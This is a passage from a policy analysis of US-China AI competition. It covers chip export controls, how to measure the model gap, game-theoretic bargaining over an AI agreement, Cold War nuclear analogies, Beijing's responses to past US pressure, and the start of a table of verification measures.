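The gap between American and Chinese models can shrink in percentage terms while staying the same in months. Suppose the best American model answers 94 percent of the questions on a test correctly and the best Chinese model answers 91 percent. The scores are only 3 percentage points apart, but the Chinese model makes 50 percent more mistakes. On an easy test, both models will eventually score close to 100 percent, and the gap will seem to vanish even if one of them is far better at harder work.

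Analysts can measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. This requires a scale on which the best models don't reach the maximum score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* provides one by combining many benchmarks, so that harder tests can still distinguish between models once they master the easier ones. The result still depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

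The measured gap also depends on when models are released. The June figure followed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding. A new American model a few weeks later can widen the gap again, so a single month does not reliably show the trend. Most comparisons cover only models that testers can access, so they miss whatever the American companies have not released. Tests can also overstate a distilled model's ability if their questions resemble the ones its developer put to the stronger model.

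Still, the benchmark results don't fit well with the expectation that the present controls will produce a growing US lead. On Bloomberg's measure, the gap roughly halved in a year, and none of the complications shows that it widened.

### Chips as a way to keep China dependent

Supporters of selling chips to China, including Jensen Huang, accept that computing power matters but dispute that withholding it helps. They say controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, because AI companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei instead. Those sales fund Huawei's next chip and encourage programmers to write software for it. If Nvidia stayed in the market, they argue, Chinese developers would keep relying on American hardware and software, and Washington could still cut them off in a crisis.

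Chinese chipmakers have grown under the controls, but supply probably limits them more than demand does. Buyers already want more chips than the companies can make, and more sales would not get them ASML's lithography machines or enough high-bandwidth memory. As long as Washington can restrict those, protecting Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition speeds up self-sufficiency less than the argument against the controls implies.

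Offering China the H200 tested the other half of the argument, that selling it US chips would keep it dependent on them. The early result was poor, because sales cannot keep China dependent when Beijing has decided to end that dependence. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the chip while they tried to build their own, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

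Bessent's remark is also a problem for supporters of tighter controls, because controls give Washington leverage only if Beijing wants the chips. But the black market suggests that Chinese AI companies still want them. Beijing seems to be accepting slower AI progress now for a more secure chip supply later, at least while its companies can find other sources.

Supporters of chip sales tend to overlook that China becomes dependent on American chips only by using them, and 750,000 H200s would train a great many models before Washington needed to cut off the supply. Sales make most sense as a way to influence China over decades, and little sense if, as McGuire believes, the next few years matter most.

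### How much of the gap the controls explain

A shortage of chips turns into a lag in time because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. A developer with fewer chips can wait until better methods bring a given result within its reach. If its rival has *R* times as much computing power, and the amount needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, the lag is roughly

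lag in years = log *R* / log *g*

If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rival's computing power will be about 25 months behind. If it falls tenfold a year, the lag will be only 12 months. These rates are illustrative, but they help explain how a huge disadvantage in chips can coexist with a modest one in models. To extend the American lead from eight months to the 18 that McGuire forecasts, Washington would have to make China's disadvantage in computing power 2.5 times as large at the slower rate and nearly seven times as large at the faster one.

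The formula includes only computing power and general progress in methods. It omits distillation and published research, which shorten the lag. It also omits factors that would keep China behind even if chips were freely available. Chinese developers were already behind American ones when the controls began in October 2022, and American companies have far more money to spend on data centres. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought more chips, but probably not as many as their American rivals.

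Nobody can measure the controls' effect directly, because that would require knowing how large the gap between the US and China would be without them. The gap has narrowed since 2025, but this does not prove that the controls failed, because China might otherwise have caught up completely. The narrowing also doesn't show how well strict controls would work, since many chips reached China despite the controls and renting chips remained legal for a long time.

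The controls very probably explain a large part of China's shortage of computing power, since the black-market prices and the demand for rented chips are hard to explain otherwise. Their effect on the gap between US and Chinese models is much less certain. They might account for one or two months of the roughly eight-month gap or for most of it, and the available evidence can't narrow the range much further.

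The November rule should provide better evidence if BIS enforces it and refuses most licences. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move their training back to China, where they will have to rely on domestic and smuggled chips. Models take months to train, so the effect would first show in models released in the second half of 2027. If Chinese developers are still about eight months behind a year after that, with rental closed and smuggling much reduced, it will be hard to argue that chips were what held them back.

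## Whether a larger American lead would bring China to an agreement

McGuire expects China to accept limits on AI and keep to them once it sees that the American lead is wide and growing. If export controls do widen the lead, whether Washington gains leverage depends on what each government would lose by signing an agreement, and a wider lead changes that loss for both.

### A bargain in numbers

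Suppose the United States and China are considering an agreement to limit their most powerful AI systems. Using invented numbers, say China values the security it would gain from American restraint at 25 and parity with the United States at 100. By signing, it would give up its chance of catching up. If China puts that chance at 40 percent, it would lose an expected 0.4 × 100 = 40 by signing, so it refuses. If tighter controls cut the chance to 15 percent, it would lose only 15, so it signs.

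So far the arithmetic supports McGuire, but Washington has to sign too. An agreement would let it avoid a risk, such as a loss of control, but it would have to give up some of its advantage. Avoiding the risk is worth 30 to Washington. It would sign while the American lead is small, because the advantage it would give up is worth only 20. Once the lead is large enough to get Beijing to sign, that advantage is worth 45, so Washington would refuse.

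| American lead | China's chance of catching up | Cost to China (gain: 25) | Cost to Washington (gain: 30) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 40 | 20 | Only Washington signs |
| Medium | 27.5% | 27.5 | 32.5 | Neither signs |
| Large | 15% | 15 | 45 | Only China signs |

With these numbers, no American lead, large or small, would produce an agreement. Together, the two governments always give up 60 by signing, because a wider lead adds as much to Washington's advantage as it takes from China's hopes. They gain only 55 between them, so at least one government always loses by signing.

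Suppose that both governments feared uncontrolled AI more and valued an agreement at 35 each. China would still refuse at the small lead and Washington would still refuse at the large one, but both would sign at the medium lead. Pressure would therefore help up to a point, after which it would make an agreement less likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) in effect argues that the gains from an agreement are larger still. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather stop if it could count on the other to stop, and concludes that rational states would need little enforcement.

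China's refusal at the small lead depends on how highly it values parity and on its estimate of its own chances, which may stay high even if American analysts disagree. Washington refuses at the large lead because its advantage is assumed to grow as fast as China's estimate falls. If the advantage rose only to 28, Washington would sign there and McGuire would be right.

Even with a larger lead, the United States might refuse an agreement for political reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) criticises a plan like McGuire's that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use some of it to work on safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The paper questions whether a United States that was winning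 would want such a regime, since the Trump administration has made AI dominance its goal and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's opposition to new guardrails in September supports this doubt, because he opposed them for fear of losing the American lead.

The example also assumes that Beijing believes American promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why a dominant United States would find it hard to make believable promises. Penalties for breaking its word that seem large today, such as damage to its reputation, might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far more powerful. Its intentions could also change under new leaders or as a result of its new power. If Beijing thought there was only an even chance that Washington would keep its word, the promise of American restraint would be worth 12.5 to China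 instead of 25. China gives up 15 by signing even when the American lead is large, so it would refuse in that case too.

Patell and Guest think the problem is easier if China is unsure that AI could give the United States overwhelming power, because modest reassurance might then be enough. McGuire's plan would remove some of that uncertainty, since he wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound threat.

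### Whether either country would keep its word

Suppose that both governments sign, and that China could gain 30 by secretly building a forbidden system. If Washington found out, it would impose a penalty of 100. China keeps the agreement if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, so the chance must be above 30 percent. Raising that chance from 20 to 50 percent would increase the expected penalty from 20 to 50, which is enough to make China comply.

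This result requires Beijing to believe that Washington would impose the penalty. It also oversimplifies by treating the gain from cheating as fixed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) links the gain to the speed of detection. A country that cheats first might have only an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival notices quickly, but a much better chance if the rival notices late. Quick detection therefore makes cheating less attractive even before anyone imposes a penalty.

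McGuire expects fear of American reprisal to keep China from cheating, but a wide American lead would leave China less able to punish American cheating. If a weak China could impose a penalty of only 40 units, even a 50 percent chance of detection would make the expected penalty 20, and Washington would gain by cheating whenever it was worth more than that.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless the United States slows down. The two governments agree that China will monitor American development, while the United States does little monitoring of China because China has so little computing power. In this scenario, a very large American lead does bring about an agreement, but only because Washington gives way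 to avoid a war.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the pause, 3.2 from cheating unnoticed, and 1.0 from a race, which follows if the rival catches the cheating in time. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the pause. This deterrence is not very reassuring, however, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

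A wider lead has two opposite effects in Gan's model. One is to give the leader more time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, partly because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time, and halving the rate at which ideas leak to it adds 2.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

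The other effect works against an agreement. If the leader expects to win a larger share of control in an open race, the pause preserves a worse position for the follower, so the follower is more tempted to cheat. When the leader's share rises from 50 to 60 percent, the period in which both countries would keep the pause falls from 18.9 months to 2.9. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The model still shows that a lead can strengthen an agreement by providing time to respond, and weaken it by increasing the share of control the leader expects to win.

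### From nuclear monopoly to parity

The United States once had a larger lead in atomic weapons than export controls are ever likely to give it in AI. In June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs require. Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked.

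The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and it was dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy. Both countries went on building. The United States would not give up its advantage first, and the Soviet Union expected to catch up. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for Moscow, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American ones.

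Advocates of pressure can reply that Stalin had good reason to expect he could build a bomb because he had spies at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed theirs, whereas China can't copy ASML's machines so easily. But AI models are easier to imitate than those machines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, leaving rivals close behind. It also cites Boudreaux's warning that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

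McGuire relies more on the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 and the agreements that followed it, including the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so the weaker power did sign. But the governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the treaty required Moscow to give up little, since it allowed underground tests and did not limit the number of weapons. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles to close the gap.

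The origins of the crisis count against the case for pressure. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described how far ahead American nuclear forces were. Within a year Nikita Khrushchev was shipping missiles to Cuba, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government and partly as a cheap way to offset the American lead. McGuire treats widening the lead and waiting for a frightening crisis as separate routes to an agreement, but in 1962 a large, publicized lead helped cause the crisis.

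China's reaction to the test ban may be more relevant than Moscow's. China was far behind both superpowers and denounced the treaty as a way to preserve their monopoly. It tested its first bomb in October 1964. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power, and signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, two months after its last test. By then China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. China was therefore willing to accept a limit while still behind, but only after it had built an arsenal it considered adequate.

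The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range nuclear weapons when their arsenals were roughly equal. The United States proposed talks in 1967, but a freeze then would have left the Soviet Union behind, and Soviet leaders hesitated. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969 and led to two agreements in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles and the United States had more warheads, so each had something to trade. Neither could expect to pull far ahead at a tolerable cost.

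The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the 1972 agreements, gives McGuire better support. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defences. The United States then began building its own system, and Moscow accepted strict limits in the treaty because it faced a contest it might lose.

Something similar happened in the 1980s, when Soviet negotiators walked out of talks after new American missiles arrived in Europe. Four years later the two governments agreed to abolish that class of missile. In both cases pressure worked, and Washington then gave up most or all of the weapons that had created the pressure. To do the equivalent today, Washington would have to accept real limits on American AI just when its lead was greatest.

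### Maximum pressure on Iran and North Korea

The phrase "maximum pressure" comes from the first Trump administration, which used it for its sanctions on North Korea and Iran. The United States was far stronger than either country, so the policy offers a rough test of whether a country that can't win will accept terms.

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program under an agreement that promised to lift many of the international sanctions that had badly hurt its economy. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, hoping for a stricter deal that would also cover missiles and Iran's armed allies. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60 percent, above the agreement's cap of 3.67 percent and close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The two countries had still not reached a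 stricter deal when American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Sanctions helped produce an agreement in 2015, when Iran knew what it would get in return. Iran had less reason to trust an offer after 2018, because the United States had withdrawn from that agreement while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese official considering a deal with Washington would take that withdrawal into account.

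North Korea tested its most powerful bomb and first intercontinental missiles in 2017, while the United Nations was tightening sanctions with China's support. Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests for several years. Supporters of pressure can fairly claim some credit for this. But Kim agreed to talk after declaring his nuclear force complete, not after losing hope of building one. A second summit, in Hanoi in 2019, collapsed over how much sanctions relief he should get for closing his main nuclear complex. He kept his weapons and continued to make more.

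China has a vast economy and can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, so pressuring it does more harm to the United States than pressuring Iran or North Korea. However, the limits McGuire has in mind would also bind the United States, so they should be easier to accept than its demands on those two countries. It demanded that they give up programmes their leaders considered vital while it kept its own weapons.

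Chip controls also work differently from the sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which aimed mainly to make defiance painful. The controls directly withhold something Chinese developers need, so they can slow Chinese AI even if Beijing never signs an agreement. That is a good reason to keep them, but this benefit is separate from the bargaining power that McGuire also expects.

### When a trailing country gambles

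A country that falls behind may take more risks rather than give up. In AI, that might mean cutting back on safety tests, releasing a powerful model early or letting AI systems improve themselves with little supervision. Patell and Guest mention increasingly reckless development as one way a frightened rival might try to keep pace with the United States.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this behaviour in 338 people who played a two-player race for money. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying.

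The experiment did not support its preregistered predictions. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. This evidence is fairly weak, because the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another.

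The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. An unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. Players in a laboratory are not governments, and a loss of control over AI would hurt both countries, not just the one that took the risk. Still, the result suggests that Chinese developers might respond to how carefully American companies behave as well as to how far ahead they are.

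*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a theoretical model in which each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may pause, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The trailing state may then keep racing because it sees its best chance to overtake. The researchers call this outcome "Subversion".

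This differs from the bargaining example, where a larger lead makes Washington less willing to stop because an agreement would end its advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader can pause and still expect to win. Neither version supports the hope that a wide gap alone will make the trailing country careful. In the model, that country pauses only if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, so persuading Beijing of the danger matters at least as much as persuading it that it is losing.

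At the extreme, a trailing government might attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt this, including that an AI programme would be hard to destroy and that it would be dangerous to strike a nuclear power over research that still looks harmless. They think the risk would grow if AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

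Those who favour pressure reply that a close race is dangerous too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if Chinese companies were level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The company thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China on safety are most promising when the American advantage is large. The near-equal case in Gan's model and the level race in Roussel and colleagues' model both support the claim that a close race is dangerous. The claim about talks has less support, since neither model shows that the follower becomes easier to bargain with as the gap grows.

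Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he is not convinced a large American lead produces safer outcomes. He accepts that the benefits of tighter chip controls might outweigh the harms, but wants supporters to admit that the controls would make cooperation harder.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that the United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. But this bargain appeals to both only while neither knows who will win. The biggest difficulty with waiting for a larger lead may therefore be that once an American victory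 looks certain, the United States will have almost no reason to accept the bargain, even though China will have more reason to want it.

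## Whether pressure and talks can run at the same time

McGuire's plan works only if Beijing keeps sending officials to discuss AI safety while BIS makes it harder for Chinese companies to get chips. Critics expect Beijing either to walk out of the talks or to retaliate. Retaliation could hurt American industry enough to make Washington end the pressure.

Washington has tested Beijing's reaction several times since 2024, though not always with chip controls and not always while AI talks were under way.

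### Chip controls around Geneva and Lima

The Biden administration kept up its pressure on China before the Geneva talks. A week earlier, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the talks, 14 May 2024, Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars and higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors. The Chinese delegation still attended, and protested. Beijing agreed in August to a second round, and in November Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear decisions.

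The heaviest American restrictions came after Lima, on 2 December, when BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines and added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. China replied the next day with a two-clause announcement. One clause banned the export of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The other barred selling any American buyer dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and ordered stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in chips and optical systems, and antimony in flame retardants and some weapons, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export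 restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

Beijing aimed this reprisal at American manufacturers. It had no AI meeting to cancel because the second round had no date, and Biden had seven weeks left in office. The December exchange is therefore weak evidence about whether pressure causes walkouts. Washington kept the memory controls, and China suspended the clause on minerals about a year later. The ban on sales to military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

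### Nuclear talks and arms sales to Taiwan

China did suspend consultations with Washington on arms control and nonproliferation in 2024, but the reason was American arms sales to Taiwan. Its foreign ministry announced the suspension on 17 July, a month after the State Department approved a sale of drones and missiles worth about $360 million.

Beijing gave up little by suspending the consultations. Officials had held only one round, in November 2023, and the Americans had since complained that China was not answering their proposals. Beijing also maintained other contacts with Washington despite the dispute. Wang Yi agreed to another round of AI talks the next month, and in September a Chinese theatre commander held a video call with his American counterpart. Xi then endorsed the Lima statement, which concerned nuclear weapons, while the nuclear consultations were still suspended.

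This is the clearest evidence that Beijing will suspend a dialogue on risk as a punishment. It also suggests that disputes over something other than chips may threaten AI talks. In May 2026, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was "the most important issue" between the two countries, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*. A large arms sale to Taiwan could interrupt the AI dialogue even if BIS never issued another rule, and Beijing would lose about as little by canceling a meeting where specialists compare test methods as it did by canceling the nuclear consultations.

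### The affiliates rule, rare earths and Busan

On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule closed the sort of loophole McGuire wants closed, and it covered thousands of firms at once.

Beijing replied ten days later. It had already restricted some rare earths in April 2025, and in October it greatly widened those controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Under the new controls, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Washington had long claimed similar power over foreign goods made with American technology. Beijing also said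 it would review applications case by case for materials used in advanced chips or in AI with potential military uses, which would have given it some say over the supply chain for American AI.

Trump then came closest to walking out, threatening an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and saying there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. Bessent and He Lifeng worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and the presidents settled the dispute in Busan on 30 October. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and Beijing suspended its October controls for the same period. The truce also capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

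The US and China had no official AI dialogue to interrupt in the autumn of 2025. Trump agreed in Busan to visit Beijing, and that visit produced the agreement to resume AI talks. But US pressure weakened. BIS suspended a new export control about six weeks after issuing it, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The older limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in force throughout.

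Rare earths gave Beijing this power because a great many products need small amounts of them. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets that contain them, and many factories hold only a few weeks' stock. In April 2025 China introduced its first licences in response to Trump's tariffs, and a month later Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

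Chip controls work much more slowly, as McGuire concedes, because China can keep using the chips it has. If both governments cut off supplies on the same day, American carmakers would probably be asking the White House for help long before Chinese AI developers fell noticeably further behind.

Washington had already traded away a technology control for rare earths that year. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

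Beijing can also apply this pressure without openly breaking a truce, since its officials can approve licences slowly or favour some customers over others. In September 2026, almost a year after China promised to restore the flow of critical minerals, Washington was still pressing Beijing over the supply.

China's rare-earth leverage should decline as other countries build mines, refineries and magnet factories. The Pentagon took a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, in July 2025. Beijing faces the same problem with rare earths as Washington does with chips, because every cut-off gives the other country a reason to make its own. But new refineries take years to build, and McGuire wants to widen the American lead during those years. His policy requires controls to stay in place throughout, but in 2025 Beijing got a US control suspended within weeks.

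### Remote access and Shenzhen

The rule on remote access followed months of smaller clashes. In July 2026, the United States imposed a 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies for distillation. China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" and, in the same statement, urged the United States to strengthen dialogue on AI, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

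On 5 August the ministry retaliated, mainly against restrictions by the American telecoms regulator. It tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasures list. A spokesperson called the measures "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). The first session of the AI dialogue still took place the next month.

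In October, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It also sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry protested both moves but said it hoped Washington would "make good use of" the AI dialogue, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. This wording suggests the ministry was not looking for an excuse to leave the dialogue.

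BIS then issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The next day, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two governments had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry was more careful, saying that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" but that it hoped for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

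Xi went ahead with the meeting and greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. Ng notes that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. On 24 November, five days after the meeting, China extended its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

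China's extension of the suspension of its export ban on critical minerals may have been a routine step to keep it in line with the trade truce. The original suspension was due to end on 27 November, 17 days after the truce. The governments had since moved the end of the truce from 10 November to 10 January, and the new suspension again ends 17 days later. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) also thought it roughly matched the truce. The extension still shows some restraint, because Beijing could have punished Washington by letting the suspension lapse.

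By early December, Beijing had announced no reprisal for the remote-access rule. It was waiting to see how Washington enforced the rule and keeping its options open, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

The effect on the AI dialogue is harder to judge. The rule may be one reason the promised November exchange apparently never took place, but nobody has reported that China cancelled it.

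| Episode | Pressure applied | Chinese response | Effect on talks | Effect on the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2024 | Licence withdrawals and tariffs around Geneva; broad controls after Lima | Protests, then bans on mineral exports in December | Geneva and Lima went ahead; no second round on AI | Controls stayed |
| Taiwan, July 2024 | Arms sales | Suspended nuclear arms-control consultations | Consultations stopped; contact on AI continued | Arms sales continued |
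| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Restrictions on firms owned by listed companies | Sweeping controls on rare earths | Summit went ahead after Trump threatened to skip it; no AI talks existed | Washington suspended the rule |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Protests and a conditional threat | Summit went ahead; no sign of the promised AI exchange | Rule in force |

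### What the episodes can support

Beijing did not announce in any of these episodes that it was leaving AI talks over an export control, so the prediction that China will walk out whenever Washington tightens chip controls has been a poor one. China has been more likely to retaliate, as predicted, and its retaliation in 2025 got results.

Three export-control episodes are too few to say much about the next one. If each new control carried a one-in-three chance of a walkout, three in a row would still pass without one about 30 percent of the time. The AI dialogue was also not running in 2025, so the table contains fewer real tests than it appears to.

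No one has tried maximum pressure either. Biden's officials issued their broadest controls of 2024 after the last summit, and the Trump administration approved the H200 for sale during the truce. McGuire would close every loophole and keep them all closed. Beijing has tolerated one rule at a time, but this doesn't show that it would tolerate McGuire's plan.

Attendance is also a low standard for judging whether talks can work under pressure. China has had little to lose by attending, because it has had to commit to almost nothing. Even when China attends, pressure might make its officials more guarded about their own safety failures. The public record can't show whether that has happened, since it contains no comparable talks held without pressure.

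Beijing had other reasons to keep its appointments in 2026. In May, CSIS had already predicted all four of the year's presidential meetings. Shenzhen was also hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, so a quarrel with Trump would have spoiled China's event. According to The Straits Times, Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, though that reason may weaken after the congress.

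CSIS also thought Beijing wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls. If so, the threat of pressure may be part of why Chinese officials come to meetings, as Bessent and McGuire would expect. But officials who come to head off controls may lose interest if Washington imposes them anyway, or if they decide that talking won't prevent it.

The scandal over Jensen Huang complicates the latest episode. The rule came out days after his resignation, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) emphasises, but officials were already working on it by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Beijing might have seen the rule as a response to a domestic embarrassment in the US and decided not to take it as a deliberate insult before the summit. Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation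 before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026) reports that Trump also planned to leave Nvidia out of the Shenzhen meeting and focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. This made it easier for both presidents to avoid the subject.

China could still retaliate against the November rule. It responded to the December 2024 controls in one day and to the affiliates rule in ten, so almost three weeks without a reprisal is some support for McGuire's view. But China has reasons to wait: BIS will decide licences case by case, the presidents are due to meet in Miami, and existing data-centre customers have until 17 February. China will also have two easy chances to retaliate in January, when its suspensions of the rare-earth controls and the mineral ban expire. It would be better to wait until March to judge the rule.

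### Trade officials and the AI talks

Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, and Washington can probably continue to exclude them. Separating the AI dialogue from the rest of the trade relationship is much less realistic, because the same people run both. When Bessent announced the extension of the trade truce on 23 September, he was also discussing the alert channel with the Chinese, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

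Bessent also helps apply the pressure. A few days before the November rule, which his department helped write, he said the Treasury had wanted "for months" to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. He is therefore asking Chinese officials to be open about AI incidents while pushing for tighter restrictions on their companies. China's commerce ministry has a similar double role, since it handles follow-up to the AI dialogue and threatened countermeasures against the rule.

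Including AI in the trade consultations gives Beijing more reason to keep attending, an advantage that critics of the arrangement tend to miss. Beijing could drop the nuclear consultations in July 2024 because they stood alone and it wanted little from them. It wants a lot from the trade consultations, including lower tariffs. A separate AI dialogue run by technical experts might have better discussions but still be the first thing Beijing cancelled after an arms sale to Taiwan.

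A breakdown in the trade talks could still halt the AI dialogue too. The governments could limit the damage by agreeing to keep the alert channel running while the dialogue is stopped, but neither has said that it will.

Some hawks worry that Washington will hold back controls to protect the AI dialogue. There is little sign of this so far, since the administration issued the remote-access rule three days before a summit with AI on the agenda. Washington made its 2025 concessions in exchange for rare earths and a trade truce. Keeping chips off the AI agenda would not prevent another concession like these, because Beijing can ask for it in the trade talks.

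## Which risk measures can work without trust

Governments that distrust each other can still keep an arrangement if breaking it would gain them little, or if each can see for itself what the other is doing. Five measures recur in proposals for US-China cooperation, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest. The later ones are harder mainly because a government would gain more by cheating.

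| Measure | What each government must do | What the other can check | What a cheat gains | What know-how leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of serious incidents | Send a prompt warning with technical details | Whether the details match its own network records | Time to hide a failure, or cover for an attack | The software flaw involved |
| Exchanging test methods | Explain how it tests models for danger | Whether a method works on a model both can download | Lessons in return for nothing | Ways to draw out a model's full abilities |
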